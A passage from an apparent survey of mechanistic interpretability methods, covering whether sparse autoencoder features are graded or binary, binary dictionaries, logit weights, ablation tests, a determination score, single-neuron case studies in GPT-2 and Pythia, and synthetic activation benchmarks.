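Testing whether a feature means the same thing at every strength requires sampling from its whole range. Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range into 11 equal intervals and rated each interval separately. The features fitted their interpretations better in the stronger intervals. When the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens it fires on are Arabic script, compared with 98% above strength 5.

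Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 firings of each of four features from 0 (irrelevant to the feature's description) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest firings of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

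It is tempting to conclude that these features are graded, but a perfect switch with some noise would produce the same pattern. In the example above, the odds that a token with reading $r$ is a closing tag are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2r-1}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The feature has only two states, but the probability that it is on rises from about 8% at a reading of 0.6 to 99.8% at 0.8. Most weak readings are false positives from the edge of a very large "off" group. Specificity that rises with the strength of the reading is therefore not evidence that a feature is either on-off or graded.

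Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes of unspecific weak firings. One is interference between features that overlap in the model. Another is a flaw in the dictionary, such as a direction at a slight angle to the right one, which Bricken and colleagues also suggest. Training a new autoencoder on the same model might correct such a flaw, but it wouldn't remove overlap between the model's own directions.

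The model might also use strength to represent confidence, in which case a DNA feature should fire more strongly as more letters confirm that the text is DNA. A little evidence from Arabic suggests that confidence isn't the whole explanation. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same text, and its Arabic feature was more specific than the first transformer's at strengths between 0 and 1. Both models had presumably learned to recognize Arabic about equally well, so some of the first feature's weak firings look like noise or the result of a wrong direction. Confidence is an even less likely explanation for a closing-tag feature, because the last four characters leave no doubt.

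Otherwise, the feature may respond weakly to related ideas, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to, or the investigator's description of it may be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to matter little. Rounding them to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. But a small reconstruction error could still change the prediction a lot, so it is better to measure the effect on the prediction directly.

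### Replacing the strengths with a constant

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran this kind of test on whole circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero, then isolated the parts needed for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. They replaced every node's value (a node is a neuron or a single channel) with one of two constants, $\ell$ if the value was below the midpoint between the two and $r$ otherwise.

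To choose starting values, they tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each node's range, setting $\ell$ and $r$ to the node's average values below and above each threshold. They kept the threshold that hurt performance least. Training then adjusted the constants while the replacement changed gradually from leaving values unchanged to a sharp step.

The model could still do many of the tasks after this, although the results were noisy. Some nodes didn't seem to fit two values but were still easy to understand. One node in a circuit for counting brackets had three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Other nodes had values that grew steadily through the text, which let the model attend more to recent tokens.

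An investigator can test a single feature by replacing every active value with the average active value and comparing the resulting loss with the loss when the feature is removed. If removing the feature raises the loss at those positions by 0.50 nats and using the average raises it by 0.02, the variation in strength accounts for only about 4% of the feature's effect on the loss. Both numbers should come from positions where the feature is on, because averaging over all text would make any effect of a rare feature look negligible. The loss on later tokens is also worth checking, since attention may carry information about the feature's strength forward.

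A stricter test is to swap a feature's activation strengths between contexts. If two values have the same meaning, swapping them shouldn't affect performance. The OpenAI models passed this test on some tasks but not others. The mean squared change in strength from a random swap is twice that from replacing each value with the average, so a feature can pass the constant test and fail this one.

A graded feature can pass both tests if the prediction is saturated. For example, the feature described earlier puts a token 10 to 15 logits ahead of the only other plausible token. Fixing that lead at 12 logits would barely change the predicted probabilities, so the histogram is still needed to check whether the feature is graded.

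Results on whole dictionaries conflict. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) finds patterns in text and by default records only whether a feature is present, on the grounds that strength is poorly understood. But classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) did worse with binary features than with strengths, contrary to an earlier finding by Gallifant and colleagues. Strength seems to carry useful information in at least some features.

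### Training a dictionary with only two values

Another approach is to build the restriction into the dictionary. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, did this because they worried that ordinary autoencoders hide uninterpretable information in the exact strengths of their features. They added one step to a TopK autoencoder:

$$f = \text{Binarise}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

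Binarise turns positive numbers into 1 and everything else into 0, so a feature either adds its whole vector to the reconstruction or adds nothing. The target $y$ is what the autoencoder or transcoder must reproduce.

Such a step is hard to train through because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the encoder would receive no signal about which way to adjust. Quirke and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which keeps the step when computing the output but substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when computing gradients. Their curve was the sigmoid $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose slope is $s(z)(1-s(z))$, with a temperature of 2, which made training more stable.

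The researchers worked with the 135-million- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. Most of the experiments used skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. To score interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 features from each of four layers. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 a set of 40 passages on which the feature fired, drawn from across its range of strengths. Llama wrote a description of the feature, then used it to distinguish 50 new passages where the feature fired from 50 random passages where it didn't. In a variant called fuzzing, Llama judged whether a highlighted token had activated the feature.

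On the smaller model, the binary features matched or beat the continuous ones on average fuzzing F1 in every layer and at every value of $k$ tested. The scores are probably too high for both kinds of feature. One binary feature for "search" got a perfect score even though it didn't fire on some instances of the word. A comparison with random text is unlikely to reveal such misses.

Reconstruction got worse, and so did the language model's predictions when the binary reconstruction replaced the MLP's output. The binary dictionaries also contained more features that fired extremely often. In layer 9, the most frequent one fired on more than half of all tokens, with no visible pattern, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%.

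These features hardly affect a simple average but dominate an average weighted by how often each feature fires. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% and scores 0.5. The simple average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57. With this weighting, the binary features lost their advantage on the smaller model and often did worse than the continuous ones.

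The weighted score is probably the fairer summary. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by interpretability, divided them into groups with about equal numbers of firings, and removed one group at a time. Removing nearly any group had a similar effect on the loss, though two highly interpretable groups had a larger effect. So how often features fire is a reasonable guide to how much they matter, and uninterpretable features that fire often leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

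The binary features did better at sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from a few features. The scores below are averages over three training runs on the smaller model. "Gumbel" is a binary variant that divides the features into $k$ groups, keeps the strongest one in each, and uses a different gradient estimate. The fine-tuned versions had extra training to make the language model's predictions match its original ones.

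| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary (Gumbel) | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In Quirke and colleagues' table, binary features did better than continuous ones in three of the four layers and worse in layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning. They write, however, that binary features did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Going by the table, knowing which features are on may be enough to detect concepts in most layers.

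### Does polysemanticity always come back?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that polysemanticity can't be eliminated. When they removed weak activations, where much of the uninterpretable behaviour seemed to be, uninterpretable features that fired constantly appeared instead. They hypothesise that the information in the weak activations moved to these new features. They say they can't prove this, and they did not check whether the new features carry the same information.

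A graded quantity could produce the same result without any polysemanticity. Suppose the model represents the whole numbers from 0 to 7 by the strength of its activation along one direction, and each number is equally common. Three binary features can reproduce these strengths exactly by adding 1, 2 and 4 along that direction. Each feature is on half of the time, and the one that adds 1 fires on 1, 3, 5 and 7, so its examples would look like nonsense to a reader. The original quantity is meaningful, but the binary dictionary has no simple way to express it. Frequent features in ordinary dictionaries may also have a purpose. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues against dismissing features that fire on more than 10% of tokens as errors.

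The results on the larger SmolLM2 model also count against the inference. Even with frequency weighting, binary features scored higher than continuous ones, at 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.67 on detection, the task of sorting passages. These results come from a single training run, and the continuous detection score is 0.670 both with and without weighting, which may be a copying error. Still, it is hard to call something ineliminable when the larger of the two small models provides no evidence for it.

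Frequent features may also depend on the training method. The Binary Autoencoder, which Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, has no TopK step. Each feature is on when its reading is at least zero, and training adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\alpha_e \sum_i -p_i \log_2 p_i \;+\; \alpha_c \sum_{i \neq j} \lvert \text{cov}(f_i, f_j) \rvert,$$

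where $p_i$ is the share of a batch of 512 examples on which feature $i$ is on. The first sum is an entropy term that discourages features from being on often. A feature that is on half the time adds 0.5 to it, and one that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07. The second sum discourages features from firing together.

Cho and colleagues report no dense features in Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. This may be partly due to how they count features. The entropy term is also zero for a feature that is always on, and they measure a feature's strength by how unusual its state is, so a feature that is nearly always on would stand out only when it turned off.

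In layer 11 of the smaller model, the Binary Autoencoder gave 3,882 features with an interpretability score above zero, compared with 2,540 for a TopK autoencoder. But its average score was lower (0.36 against 0.44), as it was in all five layers tested. The Binary Autoencoder paper attributes this to complex features that are hard to put into words, and shows that dropping some low-scoring features raises the average, which would be true of any method. The Binary Autoencoder's reconstruction error was also 1.25 to 2 times that of the TopK autoencoder.

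### From binary dictionaries to the model's own features

A binary dictionary will return on-off features whether or not the model has any, because several binary features can add up to a graded quantity. Cho and colleagues accept that their method probably splits continuous attributes, such as colours, into several features. They also tried combining groups of binary features into single numbers with more possible values, keeping the number of directions the same. With four possible values per direction instead of two, the reconstruction error in layer 11 fell by 30%, and with sixteen it fell by 40%. If every direction in the model were strictly on-off, the extra values should have helped much less, though some of the gain may come from fitting noise.

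An older method makes the language model itself work with on-off features. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, replaced activation vectors with the sum of the $k$ most similar vectors from a learned codebook,

$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i,$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to $a$. The codes have no strengths. They then fine-tuned the whole model so that it could adapt to the restriction.

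On artificial sequences from a machine with 100 states, codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same recall. Swapping one state's codes for another's moved the predictions almost entirely to the new state. But adding codebooks reduced the share of valid transitions the model made from 97% to 64%. In a 410-million-parameter language model, codebooks on the attention heads raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.55 with 64 codes active at a time, and to 2.74 with 8.

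A language model can work reasonably well with on-off features, but one preliminary experiment suggests that an ordinary model mostly doesn't work this way. When Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codes and left the language model unchanged, performance was significantly worse. The unchanged model seems to have depended on something that a few on-off codes couldn't express, whether graded strengths or simply more features.

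Failures of this kind concern whole layers, and a layer with thousands of graded features could still have an on-off feature for closing paragraph tags. Quirke and colleagues suggest dictionaries that mix binary and continuous features, which would suit such a layer better. For a particular candidate feature, the best evidence would come from a dictionary that allows any activation strength. If the feature's strengths still fall into two narrow groups, and swapping the active strengths between pages doesn't change the predictions, the dictionary probably didn't impose the two values.

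## Measuring how far a feature determines the model's predictions

A feature may fire on every closing paragraph tag, always at the same strength, and still have little influence on the model's next-token prediction. An investigator can estimate that influence from the feature's logit weights, from how the prediction changes when they remove the feature or force it on, and from how much the prediction varies while the feature is on. Logit weights take the least compute because calculating them requires no text, but they are the weakest evidence.

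### What logit weights measure

Bricken and colleagues compute logit weights by following a feature's direction $d$ from the MLP to the output:

$$l = W_U\, L\, \pi\, W_{\text{down}}\, d.$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ is the MLP's second matrix. In the final normalisation, $\pi$ subtracts the mean and the diagonal matrix $L$ approximates the scaling. Since only differences between logits matter, the researchers shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero.

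Most of the Arabic feature's weights cluster around zero. A much smaller, separate group of large positive weights belongs to Arabic characters and the partial-character tokens that help spell them. The base64 feature's weights don't separate as cleanly. A token like "fr" occurs in base64 but also as an abbreviation for French, so the model may already give it some probability, and a smaller increase may be enough.

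Logit weights also provide a check on a feature's description. Bricken and colleagues had Claude describe features and neurons from the text on which they fire, then use each description to predict which tokens the feature or neuron promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The weights can overstate a feature's effect in three ways. First, they may be too small to matter once multiplied by the feature's strength. A weight of 0.5 at a strength of 0.4 adds 0.2 to a logit, which multiplies the token's odds by only 1.22. Second, the feature may fire only where other parts of the model make the promoted tokens very unlikely. If a token has a probability of one in a hundred million, adding 5 to its logit raises that to only about 1.5 in a million. Third, $L$ treats the normalisation as fixed, although the real divisor changes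 with the text and with the feature itself. Bricken and colleagues don't think any of these problems affected the Arabic feature, but they had to intervene on the model to check.

### Which tokens matter

Comparing two features' logit weights across the whole vocabulary can be misleading. The *PLOS ONE* feature fires on "pone" in citations and predicts a full stop. Bricken and colleagues found a counterpart in their second transformer that fires in the same places, with an activation correlation of 0.98. But the two features' logit weights are negatively correlated, which makes their effects seem somewhat opposite.

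The two features do the same thing, since the full stop has a high weight in both models and every other token's weight is in the range that Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference. The correlation between their logit weights mostly reflects these tens of thousands of small weights, and the full stop's weight hardly affects it. The Arabic feature and its counterpart have a milder version of this problem, with a correlation of 0.91 for activations and 0.23 for logit weights.

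The model has little reason to control what a feature does to tokens that are already implausible. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the logit of a full stop that would otherwise have a probability of 50%. The probability rises to 98%. Adding 4 to a token with a probability of one in ten million raises it to about 5 in a million, which makes no practical difference. (Implausible tokens can still matter together, as the earlier calculation with 50,000 of them showed.)

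Ideally, one would compare features by removing each of them at every position in a large sample of text, but this is expensive. Bricken and colleagues use a cheaper score at each position $j$,

$$f(t_j)\; l_{t_{j+1}},$$

where $f(t_j)$ is the feature's strength and $l_{t_{j+1}}$ is its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. If the feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for that token, the score is 3. Tokens that never follow the feature never enter the calculation. By this measure, features that fired in the same places in the two models also tended to help predict the same tokens. For a closing-tag feature, it would make sense to look only at the weights of tokens that sometimes have a real chance of following a tag.

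### Removing a feature and forcing it on

To test the Arabic feature's effect directly, Bricken and colleagues ran text through the model as far as the MLP, subtracted the feature's contribution throughout the passage, and then ran the rest of the model. In the passages they show, Arabic tokens became less likely. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as the full stop. They compared passages at two activation levels, one about half the other. The feature helped predict Arabic at both levels and had larger effects at the higher one.

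They also forced the feature on where it would normally be off. They gave the model the numbers 1 to 10, separated by commas, which have an obvious continuation, and held the feature at its highest observed strength. The text the model then generated fitted their interpretation of the feature. This test gives better evidence than the logit weights because it includes the real normalisation and competition from the rest of the model. But a feature that dominates the output at its maximum strength may do much less at its usual strength. An on-off feature avoids this problem because it has only one strength to test.

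An autoencoder's reconstruction error can distort both tests. If one run uses the model's original activations and the other uses a reconstruction without the feature, the difference includes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the reconstruction in both runs, so only the feature differs. Subtracting the feature's vector from the original activations also avoids the problem.

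Removing a feature can make it look unimportant when other features do the same job. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied GPT-2 features that track names in sentences where the model has to choose which of two people receives something. Removing one feature lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where the feature's preferred name was correct, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. But removing the 15 most selective features together lowered the average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time. The average for the 15 features presumably includes prompts whose correct name none of them tracked, which would make the drop smaller. Even so, the model clearly had other ways to get the name right.

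### A test of determination

None of these measurements says how much of the prediction is left for the rest of the context to decide. The determination score defined earlier, the average KL divergence between the individual predictions and their mean, answers this for contexts where the feature is on. Suppose there are two such contexts, and the model gives three tokens probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in one and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) in the other. The mean is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the divergences from it are

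$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.027, \qquad 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.024.$$

The third token contributes nothing because its probability is the same in both. The average is about 0.025 nats and the mean distribution has an entropy of 0.90 nats, so the rest of the context accounts for about 3% of the remaining uncertainty.

A real test needs many more contexts, and they should come from different documents. With $n$ contexts the score can't exceed $\ln n$, so two contexts can't score above 0.69 however different the model's predictions are. A hundred tags from one web page would also give too low a score, because they share the page's style and subject.

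A low score alone shows only a correlation, because the embedding of the tag's last token could produce the same constant prediction while the feature does nothing. Comparing closing paragraph tags with other tags that end in the same token would help test this explanation, but some other component could always be responsible.

The second half of the test therefore forces the feature on, at its usual strength, in contexts where it is normally off. This gives a prediction $q_x$ for each context $x$. If the feature determines the prediction, the average of $\text{KL}(\bar p \,\Vert\, q_x)$, where $\bar p$ is the mean prediction from the first half, should fall to about the level found in contexts where the feature is on naturally.

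For example, let $\bar p$ be the mean above, and suppose the three tokens each have a probability of 1% in an ordinary sentence. The divergence is then 3.71 nats. If forcing the feature on raises them to 50%, 20% and 10%, with 20% left for other tokens, the divergence falls to 0.23 nats, a reduction of about 94%. But the same divergence averages only 0.026 nats in the two natural contexts, so reproducing the usual prediction requires something besides the feature.

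If forcing the feature on moves the prediction only part of the way, the feature may normally work together with another one. Forcing both on would test that. It also helps to remove the feature after real closing tags. If the prediction stays the same, even though forcing the feature on elsewhere produces it, the model has a second mechanism that is enough by itself. Two detailed studies of single neurons each cover parts of this test, with quite different results.

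### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" according to the sound of the next word, but GPT-2 has to predict the article before it has produced that word. Researchers studying how it does this had trouble finding any prompt that made " an" (with its leading space) the top prediction, and they gave up on GPT-2 Small. They succeeded in GPT-2 Large with a prompt that described climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%.

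They first unembedded the residual stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. The lead of " an" over " a" jumped after the MLP in layer 31. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made the model favour " a". They restored parts of the original run one at a time and measured how much of the original preference returned:

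$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{lemon}}}{\Delta_{\text{apple}} - \Delta_{\text{lemon}}}, \qquad \Delta = \ell_{\text{an}} - \ell_{\text{a}}.$$

Restoring the whole MLP in layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference. Restoring neuron 892 alone in that layer recovered 50%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing overall. This is strong evidence that the neuron matters, but it comes from a single pair of prompts and leaves half of the difference unexplained.

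The neuron's output weights have a far larger dot product with the vector for " an" than with those for unrelated tokens such as " any" and " had", which suggests that the neuron more or less adds " an" to the residual stream when it fires. It also promotes "An", " An" and "an". But a large dot product doesn't guarantee a large effect, because a neuron with large output weights could have small activations.

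To see whether the pattern held more widely, the researchers ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The stronger the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. But the trend was noisy, and other neurons with fairly high dot products may produce some of the " an" predictions. The model made " an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times in the text.

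A feature can make a token the top prediction without determining the model's prediction. If " an" has 51% probability in one context and 99% in another, with " a" taking the rest, " an" is the top prediction in both, but the determination score is 0.19 nats. The gradual rise also suggests a graded neuron, and nobody tested whether forcing it on in unrelated text would make the model predict " an". At its strongest activations, the neuron may nearly determine the prediction, and its favouring essentially one token is an advantage.

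The researchers then searched for similar neurons using the weights alone. For each token, they found the neuron with the largest dot product, then ranked the tokens by the gap between that dot product and the second largest. They found a neuron in layer 28 for " though", but its activation did not reliably indicate when the model predicted that word. The neuron also promotes " however", so text where " however" was the model's top prediction counted against it.

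They therefore also required the token to be the neuron's own best match, and ranked the pairs by the product of the two gaps. The top pair was a neuron in layer 33 and the token "i". In each of the top five pairs, the model predicted the token more often when the neuron activated more strongly. All five neurons are good candidates for a determination test, but this kind of search can't find a closing-tag feature that favours three tokens equally.

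### The German neuron in Pythia 70M

The " an" neuron acts mainly on the output, but Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron that has much of its effect through later layers. It fires on German text and is neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, a very small language model.

They collected 10,000 activations on German and 10,000 on English from proceedings of the European Parliament, then fitted a threshold on 16,000 of them. On the other 4,000, the neuron's activation separated the two languages with an F1 of 0.97. This test is easy because it has equal amounts of German and English and no related languages such as Dutch or Swedish. Setting the neuron to its average value on English text raised the model's loss on German by over 10%, which is a lot for one neuron.

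Not every neuron that detected German had such an effect. At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 of 0.85 or more, but removing most of them made no noticeable difference to the loss on either language.

Quirke and colleagues then separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. Write $\mathcal{L}(g, m)$ for the loss when the neuron contributes $g$ to the output directly and the later components have activations $m$. Let $g_1$ and $m_1$ be the values in a normal run, and $g_0$ and $m_0$ those in a run with the neuron set to its English average. Then

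$$\text{direct} = \mathcal{L}(g_0, m_1) - \mathcal{L}(g_1, m_1), \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathcal{L}(g_1, m_0) - \mathcal{L}(g_1, m_1).$$

To find the direct effect, they changed the neuron but pasted in the later activations from the normal run. For the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and pasted in the later activations from the run where the neuron was changed. The two effects needn't add up exactly to the total effect, because the loss is not linear in the logits.

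Both effects were large on ordinary German text. The neuron's direct effect is to strongly raise the logits of common German tokens while hardly changing those of common English ones. It also indirectly allows later neurons to complete German trigrams (three-token sequences). Removing the neuron more than doubled the loss on a set of 189 trigrams, and the increase came from the indirect effect.

A simplified later neuron might compute

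$$\text{ReLU}(t + g - 1),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the preceding tokens match the start of a particular trigram, and $g$ is 1 if the German neuron is on. The result is 1 only when both conditions hold. Removing the German neuron switches off every such trigram at once, which explains the large increase in loss. But when the German neuron is on, the preceding tokens still decide which trigram, if any, the model completes. The German neuron therefore enables many predictions without determining any of them. Its determination score would be high, because the next token varies enormously from one German sentence to another. Forcing it on in the middle of an English sentence should make common German tokens more likely, but it would not supply the start of a trigram.

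The trigram figure is also higher than it would be for typical German trigrams. Quirke and colleagues selected trigrams that the model predicted well with the neuron and much worse without it, and for which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. They acknowledge that this is cherry-picking and make no claim about trigrams in general. The 10% increase on ordinary German text is a fairer measure of the neuron's importance.

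The model learned most of these trigrams early in training, at about the time the neuron began to detect German, but removing the neuron at that point barely affected the model's predictions of them. The model came to depend on the neuron slowly over the rest of training, while its predictions improved little. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this dependence prevents unrelated text from partly activating the trigrams through superposition. A large effect from removing a neuron therefore doesn't show that the model had to use it for the task, since this model had earlier predicted most of the trigrams without relying on the neuron.

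### Features that act through later layers

Logit weights cover only the direct effect, so they can miss most of what a feature does in a model with many layers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether forcing a feature on really makes the tokens with the highest logit weights more likely. They gave Gemma 2 models the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned up one feature by ten times the strength of the most active feature. For the best-ranked of the feature's top 20 tokens, they then computed

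$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\, p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The feature's output score is the increase in this quantity. In the first half of the network, most scores were near zero. High scores appeared in the last third.

One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and its highest logit weights are for variants of "primary". Its output score was about 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it enough, the model repeated the word "school", as if it had just read "primary". The highest logit weights were for the token the feature detects, while later layers turned the feature's activation into a prediction of what usually follows that token. In contrast, a feature in layer 22 with top tokens such as "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and at a moderate strength it produced fluent text about a girl's hair. Like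 the "primary" feature, an early closing-tag feature could have its highest weights on pieces of tags even if it mainly made a line break more likely.

The model's design affects how misleading a feature's logit weights are. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted features whose top tokens form a coherent group. In Gemma 2 models, such features were common in early and late layers and rarer in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were almost absent from early layers but made up over half of the features in the last layer. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a feature that recognises a token also appears to promote it. Llama uses separate matrices, and the logit weights of features in its early layers mostly look meaningless.

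Liu and Deng removed features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama and measured how much the top token's logit changed. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, for features with coherent top tokens, and 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features without them. So the weights do carry information about a feature's real effects. However, they tested each feature on the text where it fires most strongly, which probably gives larger effects than usual.

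Removing a feature can also have very different effects in different layers. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed single-token features from several models and measured the logit of the token on which each feature fires. The logit fell significantly more than it did when comparable features were removed in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary. In two Gemma models, removing late features generally lowered the logit more, while removing early features caused 4 to 16 times as much disruption in the layers that followed.

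Cho and colleagues measured the logit of the *current* token, however, and a token rarely follows itself. For example, a drop in the logit of "weather" right after "weather" may have no practical effect on the prediction. Their results are good evidence that the model uses these features, but not that the features determine its next-token predictions.

Some features do much of their work by directing attention. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at earlier positions. Liu and Deng multiplied feature directions by the next layer's query and key matrices to get vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ for features $i$ and $j$, and calculated the attention score between them:

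$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the vectors. They used these scores to pick out features that should have a strong effect on attention, then removed them. For features that shape the query, the typical change in attention was at least 43 times as large as for matched features. For features that shape the key, it was 9 to 37 times as large. A closing-tag feature of this kind might help later tokens to find the end of the previous paragraph. Its logit weights would tell us nothing about that, and removing it might not change the prediction immediately after the tag at all.

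A feature's effect can change direction between layers, so measuring it only in the next layer can be misleading. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a feature in layer 24 of Gemma 2 9B whose effects on attention to the correct answer were noticeably more negative in the next layer, although it increased that attention overall in a later one. The paper's explanation is that the feature first strengthens other features, which then direct attention to the answer.

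A possible remedy is to read intermediate vectors through a fitted lens, a map trained on text to convert them into the form that the output layer uses. But the result can depend on the training text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares readings of the same internal states of the model Ministral-3-8B through a lens fitted on English and another fitted on Chinese. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, whereas lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. The paper tested whole internal states, but readings of single features may well have the same problem.

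Hoang and colleagues avoided the issue by measuring effects at the output. They took features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, removed each one in up to 64 contexts, and checked whether the logits changed in the same direction each time. Of 10,632 features that they had linked to facts about cities and countries and could test in at least eight contexts, only 25 had a consistent direction. Of 239 features linked mostly to tasks such as copying a word from the prompt, only three did. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time.

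These counts may underestimate how consistent the effects of features like the closing-tag one are. Hoang and colleagues gave the changes in all the logits equal weight, so noise on implausible tokens could hide a consistent effect on the few that matter, as it did for the *PLOS ONE* feature. They also chose features for particular tasks and studied only one layer. Moreover, a feature with a consistent effect doesn't necessarily determine the prediction, as the earlier example of a feature that always adds 3 to one logit showed. Nor is a consistent effect necessary, because a feature could have a different effect in each context and still produce the same final probabilities by compensating for differences in what the rest of the model contributes.

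Identifying the consistent features in advance with quick measurements would save a lot of work. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tried to predict how stable a feature's effect would be from its direct effect on the logits, its direction, how strongly it fires and which features fire with it. This worked to some extent, but the useful properties differed between models and dictionaries. An investigator would therefore have to measure the effects of many features in each new model before relying on these predictions.

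## Building synthetic activations with known features

The tests described so far can show whether a candidate feature is what it seems to be, but not which features the search missed. If no dictionary feature fires on closing paragraph tags, the model may have no such feature, or the autoencoder may have failed to find it. Nobody can check which is true, because a trained model doesn't come with a list of its features. Researchers can get around this by choosing the features themselves. They build artificial activation vectors from those features, train an autoencoder on the vectors, and compare its dictionary with the features they chose.

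### Making the data

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds synthetic activations from 100 features, each a random direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Each sample has exactly five active features, chosen at random, with random strengths of at least 0.5. Its activation vector is the sum of the five directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset shared by all samples. The study includes the offset because its main subject is the effect of such offsets. A TopK autoencoder with 100 dictionary features and $k = 5$ then trains on a million of these vectors, without access to the directions or strengths.

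One sample is never enough to identify the features. Suppose the true directions include $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the first two are on at strengths 2 and 1. The activation vector is

$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8).$$

But the first and third directions, at strengths 2.6 and 0.8, give the same vector, also with two features on. The autoencoder has to find directions that work for all the samples, and hopefully only the true ones do.

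Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested this hope in a 2022 report for Conjecture, an AI safety company, a year before the study by Bricken and colleagues. They used twice as many features as dimensions and generated each activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i z_i\, a_i\, t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the direction of true feature $i$, $z_i$ is a random draw that is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off, and $a_i$ is a random strength from a uniform distribution. To make the data more like a real network's, they made some features fire more often than others and made some tend to fire together.

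These features still vary in strength whenever they are on, so the draw $z_i$ doesn't make them on-off in the sense used earlier. To do that, an investigator would have to hold $a_i$ constant. Recent work mostly keeps some variation in strength. For example, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) draws strengths from a log-normal distribution that puts about two-thirds of them between 0.78 and 1.28.

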